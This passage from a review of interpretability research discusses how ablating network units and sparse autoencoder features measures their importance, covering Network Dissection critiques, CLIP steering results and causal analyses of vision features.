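A unit can also be important without matching any label. The simplest reason is that the list of concepts lacks the right one. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work by Ukita in which removing units that respond strongly to edges of one orientation reduced accuracy more than removing units that don't. Broden has no category for orientation, so Network Dissection could give such units a poor score. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, though Network Dissection finds more object detectors in later layers. A unit may also matter because it carries a little information about many classes, or because it fires when a class is absent.

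Even if removing a unit severely harms the network's performance, the unit's label may be wrong. If the network gets worse at recognising bedrooms without a "bed" unit, it uses that unit for bedrooms, but the unit might respond to pillows or folded blankets rather than beds. Gale and colleagues think the units in Zhou and colleagues' results respond to features that are more common in one category than in others, which is too weak a link to justify calling them object detectors.

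A unit's measured importance also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the CIFAR-10 network, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero. This may be because many units are at zero for most images, so the average adds a signal where there was none.

### Sparse autoencoder features

To remove a feature of a sparse autoencoder, researchers encode a layer's activity, set the feature to zero, decode the result and pass it to the next layer. The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the activity perfectly, so they need to separate the effect of the missing feature from that of the reconstruction error.

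In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) scored how well each feature matched an attribute by taking its average activation on images with the attribute minus its average on images without it. They zeroed every feature that scored above a threshold, tuned for accuracy on validation images. One task was to classify celebrities' gender without relying on blond hair. Removing "blond" features raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. On a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, the best result was a rise from 22.4% to 24.6%, and in half of the 12 layers nothing changed.

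The clearest effect was on images with misleading words written on them. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features that responded to such text, out of 49,152 in total. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of these images and by 4 to 6 points on two others, but fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that a difference in activation can identify groups of features that the network uses. It doesn't show that each feature in a group matters, or that a larger difference means a larger effect.

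In a separate test, Joseph and colleagues forced single features to a very high activation and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 (11%) concentrated the change on a few words strongly enough to count as steerable. The other 89% may still be useful, since they might work only in combination or affect a concept that isn't among the 5,000 words. The extreme activations may also push the network into states that never occur with real images.

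Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated eight features of an aircraft classifier. Sharma zeroed each feature either at its strongest location or everywhere, and compared the effect with removing a random feature and with reconstruction alone. The study also measured how far a single type of aircraft dominated each feature's strongest activations. For one feature, 78% of the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly showed the same type of aircraft, compared with 36% for another feature. Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several features and image regions, so the classifier may not depend on one feature alone to recognise a type of aircraft, even if that type dominates the feature's strongest patches.

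*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) points out that the patch where a feature fires may not be what causes it to fire, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on the eyes and nose. A score based on overlap, such as IoU, could therefore match a feature to the wrong concept, whether or not the network uses that feature.

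*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) directly compares alignment with the effect of ablation, but in language models. Its alignment score measures how far autoencoder features overlap with the model's activations, not how well they match human labels. When alignment was above its median, the effect of ablation was above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses toy models whose true features are known. In these models, a learned direction could match a true feature even though the autoencoder never activated that direction when the feature was present.

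Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in activation, may help researchers decide which features to switch off. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested predictions of whether switching off a feature would raise or lower a language model's output. Predictions from gradients were correct far more often than predictions from probes, which are trained to detect a concept in the activations.
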